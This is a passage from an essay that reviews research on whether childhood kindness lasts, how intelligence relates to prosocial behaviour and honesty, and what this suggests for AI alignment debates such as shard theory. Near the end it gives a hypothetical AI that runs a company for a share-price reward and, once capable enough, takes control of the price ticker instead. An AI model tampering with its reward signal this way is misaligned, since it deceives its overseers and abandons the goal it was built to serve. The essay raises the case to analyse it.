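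Correlations are much higher when researchers ask people who know the child. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (Hay, Paine and colleagues, 2021) followed more than 300 firstborn children in Wales and found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings at 18 months and ratings about a year later. The raters were parents and others close to the child, who had seen the child in hundreds of situations, while the Israeli experimenters saw each child in five. If the Israeli home tests had a reliability of only one third, a true correlation of 0.68 would show up as about 0.23, which is roughly what Paz and colleagues found. The ratings may also be consistent because a parent forms an opinion of the child early and then repeats it. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

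For older children, the best numbers come from *Links between self-regulation patterns and prosocial behavior trajectories from middle childhood* (Ritgens, Bondü and Warschburger, 2024), which used data on 1,657 German children aged six to eleven at the start. Parents rated them three times in about three years, answering five questions, such as whether the child likes to share with other children, for a score out of ten. The correlation between children's earlier and later scores was 0.59 over the first year and 0.51 over the whole period. A five-question scale isn't very reliable (0.64 to 0.69 here), and correcting for that raises the second figure to about 0.76.

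Ritgens and colleagues also sorted the children into groups whose scores followed similar paths:

| Path of the parents' ratings | Share of children |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 62% |
| Rising | 20% |
| Falling | 10% |
| Low throughout | 9% |

About seven in ten children stayed at about the same level, and those who moved were twice as likely to move up as down. A statistical procedure drew the boundaries between the four groups, so they are not necessarily natural types of child. The researchers had expected a steady middle group but didn't find one. Other studies have found between two and four groups, most often low, moderate and high, according to *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood*.

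Adolescence could weaken a trained disposition, since teenagers start to question their parents and care more about their friends. *A Longitudinal Study of Multidimensional Prosocial Behavior During Adolescence* (Sweijen, te Brinke and colleagues, 2025) reports on 142 Dutch participants aged 9 to 22 who were tested up to three times between 2018 and 2022. Intraclass correlations, which measure how much a person's repeated scores resemble each other compared with the scores of different people, ranged from 0.47 for helping when asked to 0.82 for giving friends emotional support. The figure was 0.75 for a game in which participants divided real money between themselves and charities.

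Helping on request was once again the least consistent form of kindness. (It was also the one that the researchers measured with the fewest questions, only two, so some of this is probably poor measurement.)

### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one child

It is hard to judge by eye whether a correlation of 0.4 is a lot or a little. If scores at both ages follow bell curves, the chance that a child from the kinder half is still in the kinder half later is

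$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians. For $r = 0.4$, $\arcsin r$ is about 0.41, and dividing by $\pi$ gives 0.13, so $P$ is about 63%. Take 200 children and put the 100 kindest in one group. Years later, 63 of them are still among the 100 kindest, and the other 37 have swapped places with children from the less kind half. If childhood kindness had no connection at all with later kindness, 50 would have stayed.

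The same correlation can be used to forecast a particular child's later kindness. Suppose the girl with the grapes is one standard deviation above average at age four, which makes her kinder than about 84% of other children. The best guess is that she will later be 0.4 standard deviations above average, or kinder than about 66% of people. She has roughly a one in three chance of ending up below average.

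| Study | Ages | Measure | Correlation | Chance of staying in the kinder half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paz and colleagues | 18 months to 3 years | Amount of snack shared | 0.23 | 57% |
| Hay and colleagues | 18 months to about 3 years | Ratings by people who know the child | 0.68 | 74% |
| Ritgens and colleagues | About 8 to 11 years | Parents' ratings | 0.51 | 67% |

(The German scores bunch near the top of the scale, so the last figure is only approximate.)

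These correlations are too modest to reliably predict how kind a particular four-year-old will be later, and the correlation is presumably lower over thirty years than over three. But a girl who falls in rank among her peers may still be kinder than she used to be, if the average has risen.

### Whether people become kinder on average

Small children do more kind things as they get older. Among the Israeli children, the proportion who comforted someone at least once rose from 41% at 18 months to 65% at three years, and the proportion who shared rose from 37% to 72%. Practical helping barely changed, but 72% of the children were already helping at 18 months.

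After that, the evidence is less consistent. In *Prosociality from early adolescence to young adulthood*, Toseeb, Pickles and colleagues (2017) summarise earlier studies. Some found that average kindness stays level through middle childhood, and others that it falls a little. Some evidence also points to a gradual decline in adolescence, with a possible recovery around the start of adulthood. They also report that individuals rarely change a lot, such as from low to high. In their own study of young people with a history of language impairment, average self-ratings of kindness stayed within the normal range from age 11 to 24.

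The German children's average rating hardly changed, going from 8.29 to 8.25 to 8.34 out of ten. But a parent who says that her son "often volunteers to help" is probably comparing him with other boys his age, so the ratings could have stayed flat even if all the children became much more helpful. Many children's ratings also had little room to rise, because the average was already above eight.

The Dutch study avoids some of these problems because its charity game used real money. Participants had ten coins to divide each time, and the average gift rose from 5.5 coins in the first round to 6.3 in the third. Allowing for the mix of ages, gifts were about an eighth of a coin larger with each year of age. Over the same years, participants agreed less with statements such as "I can help others best when people are watching me". If childhood praise had mostly taught them to want an audience,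 we would expect this kind of helping to last best, but it declined. Still, the sample was small and fairly well off, and teenagers may just learn that admitting to wanting an audience looks bad. In another task, where they divided points with a stranger, their average concern for the stranger stayed about the same.

These results show no sign of the steady decline we would expect if children were kind only because they expected a reward and the reward then stopped. But the reward hadn't stopped for most of these children, whose parents were still there and presumably still praising them. Kindness would correlate across the years in much the same way whether early upbringing had a permanent effect, the same parents kept up the same pressure, or the children's genes kept their behavior stable.

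### A year with a mentor

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the upbringing of some children at random, stop, and follow up later. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues did this in Cologne and Bonn for *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018; journal version 2020). They recruited 590 children, mostly seven or eight years old, whose families had a low income, a single parent or parents without the school certificate needed for university. They offered 212 of the children, chosen at random, a mentor for up to a year and used the other 378 as a control group.

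The mentors were volunteers, mainly university students. Each spent about an afternoon a week with one child, cooking, skating, visiting a zoo or just talking. The programme had no curriculum for teaching children to share. On average, a child met her mentor 23 times, for about 92 hours in total, and the programme cost around €1,000 per child.

Kosse and colleagues measured kindness by combining three scores. The first came from games in which children divided stars, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know. The second came from questions about how much the children trusted other people, and the third from mothers' ratings of how considerate and helpful their children were. The interviewers didn't know which children had been offered mentors, and nobody told the mentors what the researchers would measure.

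At the end of the year, the children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group, and two years later they still scored 0.22 higher. This means the typical child offered a mentor outscored about 61% of the control group at first and 59% later. The effect may have faded slightly, but the difference in how much the two groups' scores grew after the programme was not significant ($p = 0.61$).

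These figures count every child offered a mentor, including the 26% who never got one, mostly because of shortages and difficulties with arrangements. Among children who had a mentor, the effect at the end of the year was about 0.40.

This is a far better test of lasting influence than any of the correlations. Children were chosen at random to be offered mentoring, so differences in genes or parents can't easily explain the result. If the mentors had only raised the children's expectation of approval, then under the simple learning rule most of the effect would have disappeared after the mentoring ended and the approval stopped. But about four fifths of the effect remained two years later.

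It is less clear that all of the effect was kindness, because the measure also included trust in other people, which is a different trait. In separate analyses of each part, giving rose significantly, the rise in trust was of borderline significance, and the mothers' ratings didn't clearly rise ($p = 0.27$). Kosse and colleagues suspect that the mothers' ratings are too imprecise to show a change. Or the children may have become more generous with stars than they were at home.

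Kindness scores in all the study's groups, including a comparison group from better-off families, rose by an average of 0.44 standard deviations in the two years after the programme. The children may have become kinder with age, but some of the rise could come from changes in the tests. The researchers had switched from toys to money, because the children had outgrown the toys, and had moved the tests from rented flats to the families' homes. These changes don't affect the comparison between mentored and other children, because both went through them.

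The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on kindness than the children's mothers, and the programme helped most where the mother scored low. Kosse and colleagues estimate that contact with a kinder adult accounts for about 40% of the effect, and more time spent on activities such as conversation and games for another 20%. This breakdown is less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomised the offer of a mentor but not how kind the mentor was. But it fits Rushton's finding that an adult's generous example can influence children for months. It also means that the trial is evidence for the effect of upbringing in a broad sense, and doesn't show how much praise alone would have done.

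### Honesty four years later

Researchers in the same programme tested the children's honesty about four years after the mentoring ended. Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2025), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, found that the mentored children were more honest. According to blue News, a Swiss news site, 44% of them cheated in a dice game, compared with 58% of the control group.

In games like this, the child reports a roll that nobody else sees. The researchers can't tell which children lied, but they can estimate how many in each group did by comparing the number of profitable reports with the number that fair dice would produce.

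This is closer than most of the evidence to the valuation of the aunt's furniture. A difference of 14 percentage points is large for weekly visits from an ordinary student during primary school. But many of the mentored children still cheated, and honesty about dice isn't the same as caring about someone, because no particular person suffers from the lie.

### Results from other programmes

Not all attempts to improve children last so well, and some have done harm. The worst result that Kosse and colleagues cite comes from Joan McCord's 1978 follow-up of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, where counsellors had visited boys and their families for several years around the Second World War. Thirty years later, the men who had received this help had done worse on several measures than those who hadn't. For example, they were more likely to have committed more than one crime.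 A recent four-year trial of the American charity Big Brothers Big Sisters was more encouraging. Arnold Ventures' *The Results Are In* reports that young people randomly assigned a mentor had lower rates of delinquency and drug use. But someone can stay out of trouble without being kind, so this is at best indirect evidence of kindness.

Schools have tried to teach kindness more directly, through lessons in skills such as recognising feelings and settling quarrels. Kosse and colleagues describe the long-term evidence on programmes for primary-school children as scarce and mixed. A 2017 review by Rebecca Taylor and colleagues covered 82 school programmes for children of all ages, with follow-ups between six months and 18 years later. Pupils who had taken part still scored higher on positive social behaviour, but only by about 0.13 standard deviations, which means the typical participant outscored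 about 55% of those who hadn't taken part. This effect is small, but the lessons also took up much less of a childhood than parenting does.

Two randomised trials of early education found a lasting effect on children's ideas of fairness. In one, reported in *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2020), children aged three or four were randomly assigned to a full-time preschool, a programme for their parents or a control group. At six to eight, they made decisions with real rewards at stake. Those who had been to preschool preferred more equal divisions, while the programme for parents made children care more about efficiency, meaning the total amount for everyone, relative to fairness.

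The lasting difference was in which principle the children applied, and neither group had simply become kinder. Accepting an unequal split out of concern for the total, because it leaves more to go round, can be a way of taking other people into account. So can turning down a larger total out of concern for equality. It's doubtful that the adults running either programme had set out to produce this difference.

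The longest follow-up comes from the Abecedarian Project, one of the oldest randomised trials of early education. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports how its former participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The adults who had received the early education strongly rejected unequal splits, even when the larger share would have been their own. According to *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach*, they were in their early forties at the time and insisted on equality more than either the control group or a sample of younger adults from the general population.

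If this result is right, the education these people received as very small children was still influencing their choices well into adulthood. But refusing a split in one's own favour also takes away the little that the other player would have had, so a kind person might well accept a split that someone devoted to fairness might refuse. In another game, which tested trust over several rounds, the same adults also planned further ahead than the control group. The researchers think these adults may enforce fair treatment partly because it pays off later. If so, early education may have made them more far-sighted as much as more caring.

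## Whether more intelligence goes with more or less kindness

From 1969 to 1997, Sweden gave almost every young man an intelligence test when he enlisted for military service at 18 or 19. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched the scores of about 1.2 million of these men with official records of what they did in middle age. Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*.

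The 40% increase is modest in absolute terms. About 17% of the men gave to charity between 2012 and 2015, and one standard deviation of intelligence added about seven percentage points, a correlation of roughly 0.19. But the share of donors rose at every step of the army's nine-point scale, and men in the top group (an IQ above about 126) were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom group (below about 76).

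The data on giving came from Swedish tax records. Charities reported the gifts, and donors only had to supply their identity numbers, so it is less likely that cleverer men appeared more generous just because they were better at claiming tax relief. Donors' totals also didn't cluster at 2,000 kronor a year, where the tax reduction began. A bigger limitation is that the records cover only gifts of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to approved charities, so they miss informal help such as driving a neighbour to hospital every week.

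Clever men also tend to have clever parents, who may have brought them up to give. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared 5,890 pairs of male twins to see whether the cleverer twin was also more prosocial. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for every extra standard deviation of intelligence. The twin figures come from the working paper.

| Behaviour | All men | Within twin pairs |
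|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 40% | 26% |
| Voting | 31% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Factors that twins share seem to account for most of the link between intelligence and voting, and rather more than a third of the link between intelligence and giving. The rest barely shrank when the researchers also adjusted for education, income, marriage and children. Intelligence still may not cause what remains, because fraternal twins differ genetically, and one twin may have had an illness or an inspiring teacher that the other didn't.

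This behaviour also isn't always kind, since a man can vote purely in his own interests. The evidence from laboratory games, in which people decide how much money to share or contribute, is mixed. Elinder and Erixson list four earlier studies in which cleverer people were less generous or cooperative, two that found no relationship, and three in which cleverer people were more generous. These studies were far smaller than the Swedish one, but they measured giving to another person more directly than car ownership does.

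### Weaker moral convictions

In the same year, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates published a seemingly opposite result. They gave 1,320 UK adults reasoning tests and a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. People who did better on the tests endorsed all six less strongly.

Ethical Psychology's *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025) reports coefficients for care and equality together of −0.19 in the first sample and −0.18 in the second. Someone one standard deviation more intelligent would therefore score nearly a fifth of a standard deviation lower on these values. For the other four values, the coefficients were −0.24 and −0.25. The agreement between the samples makes a fluke unlikely, especially as the researchers had registered their hypotheses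 before the second study. The link with care and equality is about as strong as the Swedish link between intelligence and giving, but in the opposite direction.

Both results can be true, because the Swedish study measured what people did and the British one measured what they said they felt. One man might agree wholeheartedly that compassion is among the greatest virtues but never give anything. Another might think that it depends on the case but give £20 a month to a malaria charity. The first would score higher on the British questionnaire, but only the second would count as a donor in the Swedish study.

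Intelligence could produce this pattern in at least two ways. Zakharin and Bates favour what they call the Morality Suppression Model, in which analytical thinking dampens emotional reactions to right and wrong. Someone might then give because she has worked out that it helps, without feeling strongly about it. Or more intelligent people may be less willing to agree with sweeping statements, which would lower their scores on all six values, whatever they cared about. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because it relied on questionnaires and measured no behaviour, as Dolan (2025) points out in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*.

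Other questionnaires give the opposite result, so the difference between words and deeds doesn't explain everything. Among 581 of the Swedish men who answered a survey, each additional standard deviation of intelligence went with 0.15 standard deviations more self-reported altruism. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?* that more intelligent Chinese students reported more helping, and that greater empathy and a stronger wish to be a moral person could account for the link. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes a study in which more intelligent people valued benevolence more and tradition and conformity less. The link with benevolence came entirely from acquired knowledge, not from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

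Whether more intelligence goes with more kindness depends partly on what people are asked. More intelligent people seem to report more willingness to help, but they don't seem to report holding moral principles more strongly. Willingness to help is more relevant to whether kindness survives growing intelligence, though watching what people do is better evidence than either.

### Agreeableness and psychopathy

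Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that intelligence is almost unrelated to how much people care about others. Agreeableness, which includes being warm, trusting and considerate, is the most relevant of the broad personality traits that psychologists measure. In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues combined 196 samples totaling 109,984 people and found a correlation of 0.00 between agreeableness and intelligence.

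Opposite effects could cancel out inside an average like that, so it's worth looking at the narrower traits that make up agreeableness.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | −0.05 | 28,635 |
| Trust | 0.04 | 28,635 |
| Compassion (one questionnaire) | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion (another questionnaire) | 0.01 | 1,477 |

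These correlations are all small, and some are positive while others are negative. If the correlation is −0.07, people in the more intelligent half have about a 48% chance of being in the more altruistic half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Most of the scores are self-reported, but an error would have to be unusual to hide a large effect in so many samples.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations covering 27,094 people and found that psychopathic traits went with very slightly lower intelligence ($r = -0.07$). This does not support the image of the clever psychopath familiar from films, or Hervey Cleckley's influential 1941 description of psychopathy, which included good intelligence.

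Psychopathy has two main components, and intelligence was related to only one of them. For impulsive and antisocial behaviour, the correlation was −0.09. For the callous and manipulative side, which is closer to the opposite of kindness, it was 0.005. Cleverer people seem to be just as likely as others to lack concern for anyone else, but slightly less likely to get into trouble. (Many of the samples came from prisons and clinics, so the callous people who are clever enough to stay out of both may be missing.)

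This makes the Swedish result easier to interpret. If clever people behave somewhat better without caring more, then intelligence may mainly help people act on the concern they already have. For example, two equally caring men may both intend to give to charity, but the more capable one is more likely to choose a charity and set up the payments. This resembles shard theory's prediction that growing ability makes kindness more effective. But another possible explanation is that clever people are better at noticing when good behaviour benefits them.

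### Cooperation without kindness

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports experiments that support that explanation. The researchers gave university students a reasoning test, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and had each group play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 48 points each, and if both defect, they get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12.

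After every round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose a player is choosing between always defecting and a conditional strategy of cooperating until her partner defects, then defecting from then on. Her expected points for the match depend on which of these strategies her partner uses.

| Her strategy | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
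|---|---|---|
| Cooperate conditionally | 192 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Conditional cooperation gains a player 67 points if her partner is willing to cooperate and loses her 13 if not. An entirely selfish player who can do the calculation would therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is more than 13/80, or about 16%.

Both sets of groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80–90% of the time, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from players in the low-scoring groups who defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. They gained two points immediately but lost far more later. Players in the high-scoring groups were no more forgiving and, if anything, were quicker to punish a partner who had defected.

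The researchers then lowered the chance of another round to 50%. Matches lasted two rounds on average, and by the same calculation, the break-even point rose from 16% to 38%. Cooperation was about equally low in both groups in all but one session. Proto and colleagues concluded that intelligent players "are not unconditional cooperators". After the games, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

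Other findings fit this interpretation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players each other's test scores. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted low-scoring partners less. Outside the laboratory, intelligent people tend to trust others more, but PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting* reports that the link is only about half as strong among people who grew up disadvantaged. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* suggests that they had fewer chances to learn that trusting others is rewarded. Such a large effect of childhood disadvantage would be harder to explain if intelligence simply made people warmer.

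But strategy can't be the full explanation. When high and low scorers played together, the high scorers didn't end up taking advantage of the others, and the two groups' earnings converged. Proto and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues, in which one player sent money to another, who could send some back before the game ended. More intelligent people sent back more when the first player had been generous, and less when the first player had been mean. They had nothing more to gain from that partner, so they seem to have acted from a sense of fairness, though a conditional one. Strategy also poorly explains the Swedish donors' gifts, which brought them little beyond a modest tax reduction.

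### Children who learn to lie

All of this evidence compares different people. Making one person more capable and seeing how her behaviour changes would be more informative, and an experiment has done roughly that for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. A child needs some theory of mind to lie well, because she has to give someone else a false belief, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* explains.

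*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues, describes an experiment with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a hide-and-seek game. In the game, a child could keep a sticker by misleading an adult about where it was. The researchers taught a randomly chosen group of the children about mental states, such as what another person believes, and taught the others about physical objects. The first group began to deceive the adult consistently and still did so more than a month later. The other children lied significantly less.

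This is good evidence that extra ability can remove what looked like a virtue. A South Carolina Public Radio commentary (2015) argued that very young children are honest partly because they don't grasp that other people can believe something false, and not out of a great desire to be good. Parents' praise for honesty wasn't tested in these children until they were able to lie. The sharing by the girl with the grapes would have been equally untested if she had never realised that she could eat them all before her playmate arrived.

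The experiment doesn't show that the children came to care less about anyone. They had presumably wanted the sticker all along, and the training gave them a way to get it. They were also playing a game in which misleading the other player is largely the aim, and a child who fools an adult at hide-and-seek might never lie to a friend about something that mattered.

Children also use their understanding of other people's minds to be kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, adapted the hide-and-seek game so that a lie would win something for another person. Among 109 Chinese children aged three to five, the older ones told more of these lies, and so did those who better understood that people can hold false beliefs. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) link theory of mind to prosocial behaviour more generally, citing a 2016 meta-analysis by Kana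 Imuta and colleagues that found a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, a child in the top half for theory of mind would have about a 56% chance of being in the top half for prosocial behaviour.

The link with lying is less consistent outside the training experiment. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people want different things, or that seeing something is a way of knowing about it, later lied more. So did those better at holding back an impulse. But understanding false beliefs, which ought to matter most, didn't predict later lying.

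So the same new skill helps a child both deceive people and look after them. Which she does more presumably depends on what she wants, and upbringing seems to influence that. The mentored German children, for instance, were old enough to lie about a dice roll but did so less often than the control group.

### From differences between people to growth in one person

Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any typist who speeds up makes more. The relationship across people is the reverse of the relationship within each person, and the same could in principle be true of intelligence and kindness.

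To see how, let $K$ be a person's kindness and $A$ her ability, and suppose that

$$K = a + bA$$

where $b$ is the change in her kindness if her ability rose by one unit, and $a$ stands for everything else about her, including her upbringing. A researcher who compares different people and fits a straight line gets a slope of

$$b + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, A)}{\operatorname{var}(A)}.$$

If more intelligent people also tend to have had kinder parents, the extra term is positive and could completely hide a negative $b$. Comparing twins removes the part of $a$ that they share, so the twin results deserve more weight than the headline figure of 40%. But they still compare two different people, and neither person's intelligence changed much during the study.

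There is a little evidence from following the same adults over time. Elinder and Erixson cite a 2011 study by Russell James, which found that elderly Americans gave less to charity as their mental abilities declined. Because the study compares people with their earlier selves, differences in upbringing can't explain the result. But people in mental decline often have other illnesses, new expenses and relatives who take over their finances, all of which could also reduce giving. Even if the decline did cause the fall in giving, it wouldn't follow that people give more as they become more able.

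Growing intelligence may also have different effects in different surroundings. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people who had been cleverer children moved away from conventional social attitudes during their twenties, but mainly if they went to college. Conventional attitudes aren't the same as kindness, but the result suggests that the effect of intelligence on values may depend on what a clever person reads and whom she meets.

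Ordinary childhood development is a far larger change in ability than any of these, and average kindness doesn't appear to collapse during it. But so much else about a child changes over the same years that we can't isolate the effect of ability.

### Whether people are too limited to be good evidence

The differences between adults are also very small compared with the gap between any adult and a mind far beyond human ability, so the Swedish results are little help in predicting how such a mind would behave. If each standard deviation of intelligence kept adding seven percentage points to the share of men who give to charity, every man would give at about 12 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of roughly 275, which isn't a believable forecast.

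Anglim and colleagues checked whether the links between personality and intelligence change at high or low scores, and found little evidence that they do. That is mildly reassuring, because a danger that comes with high intelligence might have begun to show among the most intelligent people. But a trend can be steady across the range measured and still change abruptly beyond it, just as water warms steadily from 20 to 60 degrees without any sign that it will boil at 100.

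Some alignment researchers go further and argue that human values seem more stable than they are because humans are so limited. If people could rewrite their own minds or multiply their intelligence, different parts of them might last, and those might include little of what people value today. One illustration is an AI that runs a company and is rewarded based on the share price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by running the company well. Once it is strong enough to take control of the ticker that displays the price, it no longer needs the company. The three-year-olds who couldn't lie are a small human example of this, since their honesty lasted only as long as they had no alternative.

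Shard theorists reply that being able to change one's values is not a reason to do it. Suppose the woman who still shares at thirty-four were offered pills that would each give her a different set of values, and she understood exactly what each would do. If she cares about other people now, she would refuse the pill that made her indifferent to them, because she can foresee who would suffer. Similarly, the AI in the illustration takes over the ticker only if it came to want the number on it. If training had made it care about the company, faking the number would achieve nothing it wanted.

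This is a good reply to the claim that new powers must overturn old values, but it assumes that the person foresees the whole change. Values often change in small steps, each acceptable to the person who takes it. Critics add that people tend to decide afterwards that whatever they kept was what they had truly valued all along. If so, people's reports that their values have lasted are weak evidence that they have.

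Shard theorists also say that the narrow human range matters less if we understand how kindness forms, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, which lift far more than any bird can. They point out that people vary a great deal in how much they care about others, including animals that can do nothing for them. Halving a group of a thousand about ten times ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$) is enough to single out the kindest person, who may be far kinder than average. So whatever produces kindness in an ordinary person probably isn't at its limit.

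That makes it plausible that someone could build a mind kinder than most people. It doesn't show that the kindness would last as the mind became more capable, because the kindest person in a thousand has roughly the same abilities as everyone else. The comparison with birds works only because engineers eventually learned which features of a wing produce lift, and that flapping wasn't essential. Psychologists don't yet know which features of a father's praise, a playmate's smile or the fear of losing one's friends produce kindness, and which aren't essential.

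## Whether better moral reasoning makes conduct more consistent

According to the coherence view, a capable mind resolves its conflicts into consistent goals. If so, people who reason better about right and wrong should guide more of their conduct by fewer, more general principles. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether they do.

### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral reasoning by asking people about dilemmas. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the best-known one. A druggist wants $2,000 for a drug that might save a dying woman. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg was interested mainly in people's reasons for approving or disapproving of the theft, which he sorted into six stages. The table applies the stages to the aunt's furniture, with invented reasons for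 valuing it honestly.

| Stage | A reason to value the furniture honestly |
|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | "I'd be punished if I didn't." |
| 2. Exchange | "My cousin may be my executor one day." |
| 3. Good relationships | "A decent niece doesn't cheat her family." |
| 4. Social order | "Wills are useless if executors ignore the law." |
| 5. Rights and social contract | "The other heirs have rights that any fair law would protect." |
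| 6. Universal principles | "I'd want this valuation if I didn't know which heir I was." |

Kohlberg thought people move up a stage when their present way of thinking can't make sense of a problem, often because someone has challenged it. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) reports that research supports his claims that each stage is an integrated whole and that people pass through the stages in order, one at a time. His account is quite close to the coherence view, in which a mind sorts out its own conflicts.

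The main evidence is a 20-year follow-up that Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published in 1983. They re-interviewed 58 of Kohlberg's original 84 boys every three or four years, into their thirties. Nobody skipped a stage of moral reasoning, and people dropped back a stage between consecutive interviews only about 4% of the time. In a typical interview, about two thirds of a person's reasoning was at one stage and nearly all the rest at a neighbouring one. Higher scores correlated with higher IQ and more education.

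People's reasoning about imaginary dilemmas is fairly coherent and becomes more general as they grow up. This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Kohlberg had revised his scoring after an earlier version showed some students sliding backwards. Most people never reach general principles. Only a small minority of the men reached stage 5, and Crain reports that Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6 partly because researchers weren't finding people who consistently reasoned that way.

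People who reach principled moral reasoning don't all adopt the same principles. Snarey and Samuelson report that Kohlberg's first four stages appear in virtually every culture, but that principled reasoning takes various forms, including some that his theory and scoring manual left out. This fits the coherence view, on which careful reasoners may reach different conclusions, although people with different principles could still be kind in much the same ways.

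### From judgment to action

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed the early research on whether better moral reasoners behave better. Of about 75 studies, 57 found that they did. The link was clearest for delinquency and weaker for honesty and altruism. People at higher stages of moral reasoning were also better at resisting pressure to change their opinions, but Blasi found little evidence that those at the top stages were better than others at resisting pressure over how they acted.

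Later meta-analyses mostly cover juvenile delinquents. Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies in 2006 and found that delinquents reasoned 0.76 standard deviations below others their age, so the typical non-delinquent outscored about 78% of them. The gap is large, but a chaotic home or bad schooling could cause both poor reasoning and delinquency. In 2011, Eveline van Vugt and colleagues found that moral reasoning only weakly predicted which offenders would offend again, with a correlation of about 0.2.

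These studies show that better reasoners behave somewhat better on average. But most of the studies measured only one kind of behaviour, so they don't show that better reasoners are more consistent. To measure consistency, researchers have to observe the same people in several situations.

### Honest in one room and not in the next

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of about 11,000 American schoolchildren and published the results between 1928 and 1930. In one test, children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. In another, they were told to keep their eyes shut during a task that nobody could do well without peeping. Other tests gave them the chance to keep some coins or to lie about their behavior.

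Hartshorne and May found that a child's honesty in one situation was a poor guide to her honesty in another. The average correlation between two different tests was about 0.23. It rose to about 0.7 when the situations were nearly identical, such as copying from the answer key on two separate papers. They concluded that honesty is a set of responses to particular situations rather than a single inner trait.

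Hartshorne and May also measured what children knew about morality. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* compared the standards of individuals and groups with their behaviour, and Hartshorne and May's later volumes reported only a weak link between an individual child's moral knowledge and her conduct.

Later researchers thought that Hartshorne and May had gone too far. A single test is a very unreliable measure of a child's honesty, but combining several tests helps. If the average correlation between tests is $\bar r$, the reliability of a score that combines $k$ of them is

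$$\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

With an average correlation between tests of $\bar r = 0.23$, nine tests together have a respectable reliability of about 0.73. Roger Burton reanalysed the original data in 1963 and found that a single general factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the differences between children on the tests he kept. In 1983, Philippe Rushton and colleagues argued more broadly for pooling measures. So some children were more honest overall than others.

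Pooling doesn't make a child's behaviour on any one occasion much more predictable, though. Even a perfect measure of her general honesty would correlate with a single test at only $\sqrt{0.23}$, or about 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, a child in the more honest half overall would have about a 66% chance of being in the more honest half on that test.

Shard theory predicts roughly this unevenness. The general factor counts slightly against a version of the theory in which values never spread beyond the situations that produced them, but few people hold that version. The unevenness means that kindness can be real and lasting and still be absent on a particular occasion. A woman whose father praised her for sharing food as a child may never think of sharing credit at work.

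Inconsistent honesty may also come from a consistent goal. A child who copies when the answer key is on her desk but doesn't peep when a teacher might see her could be consistently trying to get good marks without being caught. The tests can't always show whether a child's goals vary or only her honesty does.

Few researchers have asked directly whether cleverer children are more consistent. *An application of generalizability theory to the consistency-specificity problem* describes one attempt, in which researchers observed 65 primary-school children in five situations that called for persistence rather than kindness. They expected consistency to depend on intelligence, gender and family background, but found support for only some of their predictions.

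### Ethics professors

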